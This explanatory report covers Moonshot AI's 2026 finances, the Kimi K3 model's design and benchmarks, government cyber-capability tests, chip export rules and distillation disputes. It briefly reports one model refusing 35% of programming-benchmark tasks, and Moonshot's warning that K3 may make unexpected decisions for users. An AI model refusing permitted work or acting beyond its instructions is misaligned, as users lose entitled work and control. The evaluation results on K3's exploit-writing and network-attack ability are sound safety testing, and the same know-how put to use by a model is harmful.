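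Moonshot charged 58% more for K2.6's input tokens than for K2.5's. Zhipu and MiniMax also raised their API prices that spring, because demand was strong and computing power was short. Some of Moonshot's business customers offered guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access. These offers are among the strongest evidence of demand in this period, because customers seldom commit that much money to a service they could easily get elsewhere.

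By mid-June, Moonshot's ARR had passed $300 million and API sales to developers made up more than 70% of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. At an ARR of $300 million, that would be more than $210 million a year from the API and less than $90 million from everything else, mainly subscriptions.

### How fast was it growing?

The sources give only approximate dates for the ARR milestones: $100 million in early March, $200 million in April, and $300 million in mid-June. The growth rate depends a lot on when in April the company passed $200 million.

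| Period | If it reached $200 million on 1 April | If it reached $200 million on 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $200 million | about 120% a month | about 45% a month |
| $200 million to $300 million | about 18% a month | about 31% a month |

Growth slowed in percentage terms on either date but was still very fast. Higher prices explain only part of the rise. Even if April's full 58% price increase had applied to all API use, customers would have had to use over a quarter more to double the company's API revenue.

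The sources of these figures could see real numbers, but all of them gained from a higher valuation. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) attributes the March and April figures to Wang Xinyu, a partner at the Meituan fund that led the May round. HF Capital, the source of another April figure, advised investors in the same deal. Moonshot gave the June figure to prospective investors while it was asking them for money. ARR can also overstate the yearly revenue of a company whose customers pay by use, because a developer who runs up a large bill in April may spend nothing in May.

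### Growth, or a rush for scarce shares

At $20 billion, Moonshot was worth 100 times its ARR. The June talks, at $30 billion to $31.5 billion, kept the ratio between 100 and 105. The best argument that the higher valuation reflected growth is that revenue also rose by half from April to June. MiniMax was more expensive by a similar measure. In May the market valued it at $32 billion, over 300 times its annualized revenue of about $102 million, which is based on $25.6 million in the last quarter of 2025. MiniMax's revenue had probably grown by May, which would make the gap between the two companies' ratios smaller.

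Moonshot's valuation more than doubled in seven weeks between December and February. Its ARR had not yet reached $100 million, and Kimi Claw had been on sale for a few days at most. K2.5 was new and popular, but the company's finances can hardly have changed enough to justify the increase.

The price of Moonshot's rivals had changed. One of Cheng's sources said that Zhipu's and MiniMax's market values had given investors an "anchor", a figure for working out Moonshot's price. Cheng's sources describe a "scramble" in which investors who had missed the previous round accepted a much higher price in the new one, under pressure from the people whose money they managed. One new investor mentioned in the article, Cathay Capital, had said the previous May that it did not invest in general-purpose AI models. (The English version of the article gives Moonshot's valuation as $100 billion, ten times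 too high.)

A comparison of the valuations supports this to a surprising degree. The June value for Zhipu comes from Dina (2026), *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*.

| Date | Moonshot, agreed or under discussion | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot as a share of Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | $4.8 billion | $13 billion | $15.2 billion | 37% |
| 17 February | $10 billion | $28 billion | $33 billion | 36% |
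| 6 May | $20 billion | $53 billion | $32 billion | 38% |
| 8 June | $30 billion | $80 billion | not given | 38% |

Moonshot's valuation stayed at a little over a third of Zhipu's while both grew sixfold, except during the March talks. Both rivals were then trading at $30 billion to $40 billion, so the $18 billion discussed for Moonshot was 45% to 60% of Zhipu's value. By the May deal, Zhipu's value had risen enough to restore the earlier ratio. Four data points could line up by chance, and the same surge in demand for Chinese coding models may have lifted both companies. Still, investors pricing Moonshot mainly on its own revenue would be unlikely to arrive repeatedly at the same fraction of a competitor's market value.

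The May round's price is also weaker evidence of Moonshot's value than the Series C's because of how the round was structured. IDG, apparently a new investor, had supplied 30% of the Series C money in December. Meituan, a shareholder since at least early 2024, supplied little more than 10% of the $2 billion raised in May. Moonshot was also opening each round before the last had closed, so investors who waited could expect to pay more within weeks. Cheng describes these overlapping rounds as a way to raise the company's valuation faster.

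The rivals' share prices explain much of how Moonshot's valuation reached its February level, and revenue growth probably explains why it held up afterward. Yang had argued that Moonshot did not need the stock market, but the private investors he preferred were using stock market prices to value the company.

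## Kimi K3, July 2026: the model the round was meant to pay for

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, six and a half months after Yang told staff that the Series C would help pay for it. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model that accepts text, images and video, up to 1 million tokens at a time. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, compared with about 1 trillion and 32 billion for K2. Until K3, the largest Chinese models were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

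The weights and the technical report followed on 27 July. Until then, outsiders had to guess the number of active parameters, which largely determines what a model costs to train and run. In *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, DeepLearning.AI estimated 50 billion, less than half the true figure. Rots (2026), a programmer, rebuilt the design from the report in the code repository *Kimi K3* and counted 104.1 billion.

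Most of the design changes since K2 either make long inputs cheaper or keep a much larger model stable during training.

### A memory of fixed size

In ordinary attention, the model stores a key and a value for every token it has read. The value is the information that later tokens get if their queries match the key. For each new token, an attention head compares the token's query with every stored key and takes a weighted average of the values. The millionth token therefore needs a million comparisons in every head, and the store grows with each token. This affects agents most because every file they open and every tool they call adds to the input.

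Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size, 128 rows by 128 columns in each head. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* sets out the procedure. For each new token, with query q, key k and value v, the head does four things to its table S:

1. Forget: multiply each row of S by its own retention factor, a number between about 0.007 and 1 that the model computes from the token.
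2. Erase: look up what S now returns for k, and subtract a fraction β of it.
3. Write: add β × k × v, which stores the new value under that key.
4. Read: multiply q by S to get the output.

The work is the same for the tenth token as for the millionth.

Suppose, for simplicity, that keys have two numbers, values have one, β is 1, and nothing fades. A document gives the price of tea as 5 and the price of coffee as 8. If tea's key is (1, 0) and coffee's is (0, 1), the table holds 5 and 8. Later the document changes the price of tea to 7. The simplest methods of this kind, known as linear attention, only add new values, so the tea row would hold 12. KDA erases the 5 before adding the 7, so the row holds 7.

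Forgetting makes room for new information. A row that keeps 99.9% of its contents at each token still has 37% of them after 1,000 tokens, while a row that keeps 90% has almost nothing left after 100. With a separate rate for each row, a single head can hold some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. Moonshot compared separate rates with a single shared rate in Kimi Linear, a small model it released in October 2025 to test the design. KDA reached full accuracy on two of three memory exercises in about a third of the training steps.

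K3 also added the lower limit of 0.007, which Kimi Linear did not have. AI chips work much faster when they process 16 tokens together, but this requires dividing by the forgetting that has built up over those tokens. In Kimi Linear, the divisor could get so close to zero that the result was too large for the chip's compact number format, and part of the calculation had to use a slower method. With the limit, the result stays below e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which fits in that format. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, ranks this small change among the most instructive things in the report.

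### Why 24 layers keep full attention

A table of fixed size cannot store everything exactly. In the example, a third product needs a key that overlaps with the first two, such as (0.6, 0.8) for cocoa. Looking up cocoa before the document gives its price would return 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.6, a meaningless mixture of the other prices. K3's tables have 128 rows, so some keys must overlap once the input is longer than 128 tokens. KDA alone could easily lose an exact name or number from half a million tokens back.

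K3 therefore uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, which makes 24 full-attention layers and 69 KDA layers. The full-attention layers can still find any earlier token. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) write in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that Moonshot's work on Kimi Linear had shown that three KDA layers for each full one best balanced quality and cost. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that K3 repeats Kimi Linear's pattern of 7 full layers in 27, though it has 58 times as many parameters, and treats this as support for its theory that capable models settle on similar proportions.

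The full-attention layers use a compressed form of attention from DeepSeek, as K2 did. Su Jianlin, a prominent Moonshot researcher, said the team kept it because they had found nothing better and did not want to change too many parts of the design at once. Moonshot had been cautious about K2's design for the latter reason too.

The mixture saves memory on long inputs, according to Codepointer's figures. Each full-attention layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, so 93 such layers would need about 112 gigabytes for an input of 1 million tokens, while K3's 24 need 29. The KDA tables add only 0.2 gigabytes, however long the input is. For inputs shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than a model with full attention throughout, because the tables take up their full space from the first token.

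In practice the saving is smaller, because the provider needs copies of the tables from earlier points in a long conversation to reuse its previous work when the user continues. Chen and colleagues report that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens. A full-length input would then need about 32 copies, or 7 gigabytes.

### Attention Residuals

K3 has 93 layers, up from 61 in K2. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total to the next layer. By the end of a deep model, a useful output from the third layer is one of dozens of terms in that total. Later layers have to produce larger and larger outputs to make a difference, which can destabilise training.

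With Attention Residuals, each layer uses a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. To set the weights, it compares a learned query with what each earlier layer produced for the current token, then converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Layer 90 could, for example, give 60% of the weight to an early output. The query is the same for every token, but the weights vary because the earlier outputs do.

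Moving 93 separate outputs between chips would be slow. K3 instead groups its layers into eight blocks, seven with 12 layers and one with nine, and adds up the outputs within each block. Each layer then draws selectively on the block totals. Chen and colleagues report that a model with this feature learns as much as a standard model trained with 1.25 times the computation, and that the feature adds about 4% to the work of training across many chips.

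### Keeping 896 experts stable

K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. K2 selected eight of 384 and had one shared expert. The experts are on different chips, so selecting twice as many would normally double the data those chips exchange. K3 avoids this by compressing each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the selected experts.

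The compression creates a long chain of matrix multiplications with nothing to limit the size of the results, which can grow out of control in a model this large. To prevent this, K3 rescales the experts' combined output to a standard size before expanding it again. It also limits the two numbers that each expert multiplies together, using the function β × tanh(x/β), where β is the limit. The limits are 4 and 25, so the product cannot exceed 100. With a limit of 4, an input of 0.5 becomes 0.497, almost unchanged, while an input of 40 becomes 4.

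The harder task is to keep all the experts in use. The router picks the highest-scoring experts for each token, so an expert that does well early gets more training, improves and is picked more often, while others get no tokens and learn nothing. DeepSeek-V3 addressed this by raising the scores of underused experts and lowering those of overused ones in small fixed steps. With nearly 900 experts, small steps correct the balance too slowly and large ones overshoot.

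K3's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the adjustment directly. In a batch of 1 million tokens, each expert's fair share is 1,000,000 × 16 ÷ 896, or about 17,900 tokens. For every token, the method finds the score of the expert in 17th place, the first to miss selection. It then measures how far each expert was above or below that score, and picks the adjustment that would have put the expert above it for exactly its fair share of tokens. The adjustment takes effect in the next batch. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the loads even out within a few steps. After training, the adjustments stay fixed.

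### Did Moonshot reach ten times K2's computation?

By some accounts, Yang's letter set a goal of raising K3's "equivalent FLOPs" at least tenfold, presumably over K2. This measure counts gains in efficiency as well as computation. The technical report puts the efficiency gain over K2 at about 2.5 times, which Neurohive explains to mean that K3 reaches the same prediction error on unseen text with about 2.5 times fewer FLOPs. Attention Residuals may account for a factor of 1.25. If the gains multiply, that leaves a factor of 2 for everything else, including better training data.

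Neither Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), nor its model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, gives the number of training tokens or the total FLOPs. K2's main training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, going by Bai and colleagues' figures. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 104 billion × 1 trillion, or 6.2 × 10²³, FLOPs. At that rate, using ten times K2's compute would have taken about 48 trillion tokens.

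| Efficiency gain over K2 | FLOPs needed for a tenfold rise | Training tokens needed | Chip rental at K2's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 48 trillion | $41 million |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 32 trillion | $28 million |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 19 trillion | $16.5 million |

K3 does 3.25 times as much arithmetic per token as K2. With the 2.5-fold gain, training K3 on the same amount of text as K2 would have multiplied equivalent FLOPs by 8.1. Moonshot needed 23% more text to reach a tenfold increase.

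K3 probably trained on at least the 19 trillion tokens it needed to meet the goal. K2 trained on 484 tokens for each active parameter. At the same ratio, K3 would have trained on 50 trillion tokens, enough for a tenfold rise without any gain in efficiency. Moonshot did retune the ratio for K3, but it would have missed the goal only by cutting the ratio more than 60%, to below 184.

This conclusion depends on the 2.5-fold gain, which is Moonshot's own figure and may not have held at full size. If the gain was only 1.5-fold, Moonshot would have needed about twice as much text as K2 was trained on. It may well have used that much, but the conclusion would have weaker support.

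The calculation also leaves out everything after pre-training. Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, general agents and programming agents) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to imitate all nine. During training and testing, K3 worked in 51.2 million virtual computers, though these were paused for much of the time while the model reasoned.

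### Results at launch

K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. It was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, and far ahead of the next open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, at 51. Another testing firm, Vals AI, ranked K3 second of 39 models.

On WebDev Arena, where people judge models' web programming without knowing which model did the work, K3 ranked first of 99 models and was the first open model to take the top spot. It scored 1,678 points and Fable 5 scored 1,634. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 44-point lead means people would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 56% of the time.

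Moonshot's own results, in per cent, show where K3 was strong and weak:

| Test | K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
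| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| CritPt (research problems) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

K3 did best at searching the web and worst on research-level reasoning, which Moonshot names as the main thing to improve. Its lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because Fable 5 refused requests on 35% of the tasks, and an older Claude model took over those requests.

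Some of K3's scores also went up between the launch post and the model card. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, K3 rose from 37.6% to 41.0%, and on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, from 73.2% to 76.5%. Each change moved K3 from below GPT-5.6 Sol to above it, while the American models' scores stayed the same. The new APEX-Agents score comes from a public leaderboard, but the model card doesn't explain the Toolathlon change.

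Moonshot was more modest about K3 than some of the press was. Gordon's (2026) headline, "Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory", put K3 level with Fable. In its launch post, Moonshot said that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the gap. It also warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear.

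K3 compared better on cost. According to Moonshot's figures, reported by Neurohive, a BrowseComp task cost $2.03 with K3, about twice as much with GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly ten times as much with the Claude models. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, K3 scored four points lower than Fable 5 at 38% of the cost. Cost per task is a better guide than price per token, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. But Moonshot ran these comparisons itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the programming comparison because the test is private.

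### Government tests of K3's hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it much weaker at hacking than the best American models, but better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking.

| Test | K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | not given as a number |
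| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | not given as a number | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The strongest models completed it in six or seven of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, badly protected organisations whose network an attacker has already entered.

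K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. Once Moonshot had published the weights, it could not recall or restrict copies that people had already downloaded.

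K3 did better in Moonshot's own security tests, where it wrote working attacks for 14 of 36 known flaws, compared with eight for GLM-5.2. This is consistent with the government result of 0 in 41, because ExploitBench uses only flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, a heavily defended target, while ten of K3's 14 successes came from a set of flaws in ordinary application software. Moonshot also had K3 search widely used software for new flaws. Human reviewers confirmed about 70% of the findings they checked, including 16 previously unknown flaws.

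The same skills are useful for defence, where K3 stood out less. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested how well models find cyberattack reports that would help detect similar attacks. K3 scored 0.86 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model about a hundredth of K3's size, scored 0.93.

### K3.1 Pro and the remaining gap

Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further post-training. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 53. K3 scored 57 in July, but the two scores are not comparable. Artificial Analysis must have made its index harder in between, because Fable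 5.1 also scored seven points less than Fable 5 had.

Moonshot later posted the weights on Hugging Face (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). It had deliberately limited the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Such limits are harder to enforce in an open model because users can train it further.

By 3 December K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and no other open model was closer. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) using Artificial Analysis scores.

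TechNode had described the aim for K3 as matching "global frontier capabilities by 2026", and Moonshot very nearly did so. In October only one American model scored higher on the index, although three months is a long delay in a field where leading companies release new models every few weeks.

Yang's letter set the aim of catching up in pre-training, and whether Moonshot did so is harder to judge. K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that it came close. It has the same pre-training as K3, and later training could hardly have lifted a poor base model past three leading American models. But its rivals may have had stronger base models and improved them less in later training. K3's weak results on research problems and Humanity's Last Exam suggest that some gap in knowledge or basic reasoning remained in July.

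### Price and licence

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for K3 and $15 per million output tokens. The sum of these prices is nearly six times the sum for K2 in September 2025. Input that the model had recently processed cost $0.30 per million tokens, because Moonshot could reuse stored computation.

For agents, that discount matters more than the $15 price. Chen and colleagues recorded real programming sessions in which a typical step had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. If 90% of the input qualifies for the discount, about the rate Moonshot reports for programming, the step costs 8.8 cents, including less than one cent for output. Without the discount, it would cost 43 cents. A typical session had 65 steps, so it would cost about $6 with the discount and $28 without.

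K3.1 Pro was a third cheaper, at $2 and $10. Willison notes that GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much.

The licence changed as well. K2's only required very successful products to display the model's name. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes K3's as a modified MIT licence, based on a short, permissive licence common for open software. But the model card names a separate "Kimi K3 License", which Diogenes / Oratis found more restrictive than the licences on the code that Moonshot released alongside the model. It reportedly requires large hosting companies to pay up to 30% of their revenue. If the full 30% applied to a host's revenue from K3, Moonshot would receive $4.50 of every $15 that the host's customers paid for output.

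Such a fee makes it harder for hosts to undercut Moonshot. On 30 July, in K3's first days, no provider on OpenRouter charged less than Moonshot's own prices of $3 and $15. The fee may be part of the reason, though K3 is also expensive to host.

### Not enough capacity for new subscribers

Moonshot soon had more customers than it could serve and stopped accepting new subscriptions, reportedly within 48 hours of the launch. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* attributes the pause to a shortage of computing power and dates it before 27 July, when Moonshot released the weights and others could first run K3 independently.

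K3's size made a shortage likely. At about 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up around 1.4 terabytes. Chen and colleagues found that they did not fit on a single server with Nvidia's B200 chips. A server with the newer B300 chips could hold them, with room for about 3.25 million tokens of users' input. But it got no more work done when handling more than about eight programming sessions at once, and beyond that point it kept discarding stored work and redoing it.

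At eight sessions per server, a hypothetical 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need 1,250 servers, or 10,000 chips at eight per server. Moonshot could do better than that early test, and it recommends spreading K3 over 64 or more chips, which uses them more efficiently. Still, launching a model this demanding is risky for a company that sells fixed-price subscriptions, because each heavy user occupies expensive hardware without paying more.

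### What the Series C can have paid for

Moonshot has not published a budget for K3 and pools the money from its funding rounds, so the dates are a better guide to which round paid for it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, assumes in its work on Chinese developers that a company pays for a model's computing several months before releasing it. On that assumption, most of K3's training took place in the first half of 2026. The $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May probably arrived in June, too late to pay for much of it.

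CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that the Series C and the February deal together brought in more than $1.2 billion. Moonshot already had about $900 million before the Series C, if Yang's cash figure was right. The company almost certainly paid for K3's training from these funds.

The main training run would have cost $16.5 million to $41 million (see the table above), or 3% to 8% of the Series C. Experiments, post-training, salaries and other models cost far more. The StepFun chairman's estimate of 3 to 5 billion yuan a year for base models comes to about $230 million to $380 million for the six and a half months from the letter to K3's release. By that estimate, the Series C alone could have covered all of Moonshot's model development in the period, with at least $120 million left over.

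But Moonshot could also have paid those costs from the $900 million it already had, so it did not strictly need the Series C to build K3. The round let it spend heavily on the model without running down its reserves. Low reserves would have left it in a weak position if K3 had failed and it had needed new investors in the summer.

Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May, only weeks before the launch and in time to pay for serving customers. It still had to turn subscribers away, so by July its problem was probably getting enough chips rather than paying for them.

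## The disputes over chips and training data, February to November 2026

Because of US export controls, Moonshot could not end the shortage simply by buying advanced chips. It depends on firms in China or abroad that already have them. After K3's release, American officials accused the company of getting around the controls and of training its models on the output of American models.

### What $500 million rents

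The B300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026, according to a price index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In November the price fell to $7.19. At $7.72 an hour, $500 million would rent about 7,400 of the chips for a year, or about 65 million chip-hours.

If Moonshot met its reported goal of a tenfold rise in equivalent FLOPs, K3's main training run took between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations, depending on how much more efficient its methods were than K2's. A B300 might perform 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

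| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| B300 chip-hours | 3.7 million | 9.3 million |
| Cost at $7.72 an hour | $29 million | $71 million |
| Share of $500 million | 6% | 14% |

At this price the Series C would pay for 7 to 17 such runs. The cost per run is higher than the $16.5 million to $41 million estimated at K2's rates because a B300 rents for almost four times the $2 assumed there but does only a little more than twice the work. The table shows what the money would buy in late 2026. Moonshot trained K3 months earlier and probably used some older chips, so its actual bill may have been quite different. The calculation also assumes that someone is willing and allowed to rent Moonshot the chips.

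### Buying chips and renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the export controls. Sellers need a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to supply a Chinese company's operations outside China, so a Beijing firm cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary.

In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency that had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement. Some companies may have thought for a while that the requirement no longer applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may then have acquired Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without a licence. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing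 Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. It also stated that legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

The controls are looser for the H200, the most powerful chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of such chips to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chinese buyers also needed their own government's permission. Later that month Beijing let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent buy H200s, according to a Reuters report summarised in Finviz's *Alibaba Backed Moonshot AI Upgrades Its Flagship Model*. Moonshot was not among them, but two of the three were its shareholders.

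Renting chips was easier than importing them. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, because the customer does not receive the chip, and it repeated this in 2014. Until November 2026 US export controls therefore did not bar a data centre from giving Chinese customers remote access to chips that could not be shipped to them without a licence, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026), which summarises Reuters' reporting.

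A third option is to train on Chinese chips, which US rules cannot easily stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on domestic hardware. K3 is much larger than LongCat-2.0, and Moonshot's preference for foreign data centres suggests it still finds Nvidia's chips worth the trouble.

### Which chips trained K3?

On 22 July, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules. He wrote on X that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The GB300 is a system built around the B300 chip. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according to Stan. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire,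 Part 1*, reports that the US government was also investigating Moonshot.

About a week later, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's cloud business was supplying Moonshot with some 20,000 Nvidia chips, a substantial part of its total computing power. Several sources said the agreement was specifically for H200s. According to The Next Web's summary of the story, Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster. A Reuters account carried by the American radio station WDEZ says only that Moonshot "has access to" the chips, which are from the Hopper generation.

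Alibaba replied to Reuters: "The alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless." This denies only the supply of H200s. The H800s used for K2 are also Hopper chips, and Alibaba's cloud unit had a large stock of older Nvidia chips, so it could have supplied Moonshot with 20,000 of those and the statement would still be true. The Next Web points out that Alibaba did not deny the agreement itself.

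A cluster of this size would have been enough for K3's main training run. 20,000 Hopper chips would finish it in 17 to 43 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But Moonshot also needed computing power for experiments, for nine specialised versions of the model and for its customers. The cost of renting the whole cluster for a year is therefore a much better indication of where such money goes than the cost of one training run. Even at $2 an hour per chip, a year's rental would cost $350 million, or 70% of the Series C.

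Moonshot seems to have used Blackwell chips too. Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia hardware that included Blackwells, and Bloomberg reported that the company had access to them through Southeast Asia. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. But the two news organisations and a White House official agree that Moonshot had access to Blackwells, and the company did not contradict Kratsios when asked. It is much less clear how Moonshot got the chips and how much of K3's training ran on them.

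### What was lawful at the time

Kratsios's two verbs, "acquired" and "accessed", describe acts that the law treated very differently.

| How Moonshot could have got the computing power | US export rules before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying Blackwell servers, directly or through a foreign subsidiary | The seller needed a licence |
| Renting Blackwell chips in Thailand from a non-Chinese owner | Not barred, on BIS's published view |
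| Renting H200s that Alibaba had imported | Depended on Alibaba's licence and its conditions |
| Renting older Hopper chips that Alibaba owned | Not barred, if Alibaba had obtained them lawfully |

The ban covered supplying the chips to Chinese firms, but not every use of them by those firms. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers without anyone obtaining a licence, somebody broke the rules, whereas using GB300s in a Thai company's data centre could have been legal. Headlines about "banned chips" tend to obscure this distinction.

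The US government has since tried to narrow the gap between the two. Its November rule includes statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice would have a reasonable defence, but could no longer be sure that the government would accept it.

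### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts using them for this purpose.

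"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

For B300s, which are more than twice as fast, the limit is at most about 330 chips. On 760 H200s, K2's main training run would have taken less than four months. K3's would have taken at least 15 months, by which time competitors would have released several new models. The 20,000 chips in Bloomberg's report are about 26 times the 760-chip limit.

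Renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites would not help much with training, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data over fast connections. BIS also counts linked data centres as one. Small sites are more useful for serving customers, since Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips, but serving thousands of users at once takes far more.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil now also require a licence, with an exception for many American-owned operations. BIS could grant licences, so the rule does not by itself cut Moonshot off. But few data centre owners will want to build for a customer they may have to drop, and by late November some in Asia were approaching American clients to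 replace Chinese demand.

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A one-year gap after K3 would put the next model, K4, in July 2027, and Faisal also suggests that K4 might slip to the middle of that year.

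The forecast also gives some indication of where Moonshot's computing power is. If the pace of development depended only on the number of chips, taking twice as long would mean that about half of them were abroad. Design work, data and staff also affect the pace, so this is only a rough guide. Access to chips matters more for K4 because Moonshot wants it to be significantly larger than K3, according to two of The Information's sources, and was already looking for more Blackwells to train it.

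### Anthropic's accusations

The dispute over distillation began in February 2026, before K3 existed. Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold millions of conversations with its Claude models, and of training on the answers. It later accused Alibaba and Zhipu as well.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Claim about Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Took part, with DeepSeek and MiniMax, in distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts |
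| 22 July | Michael Kratsios | Distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 |
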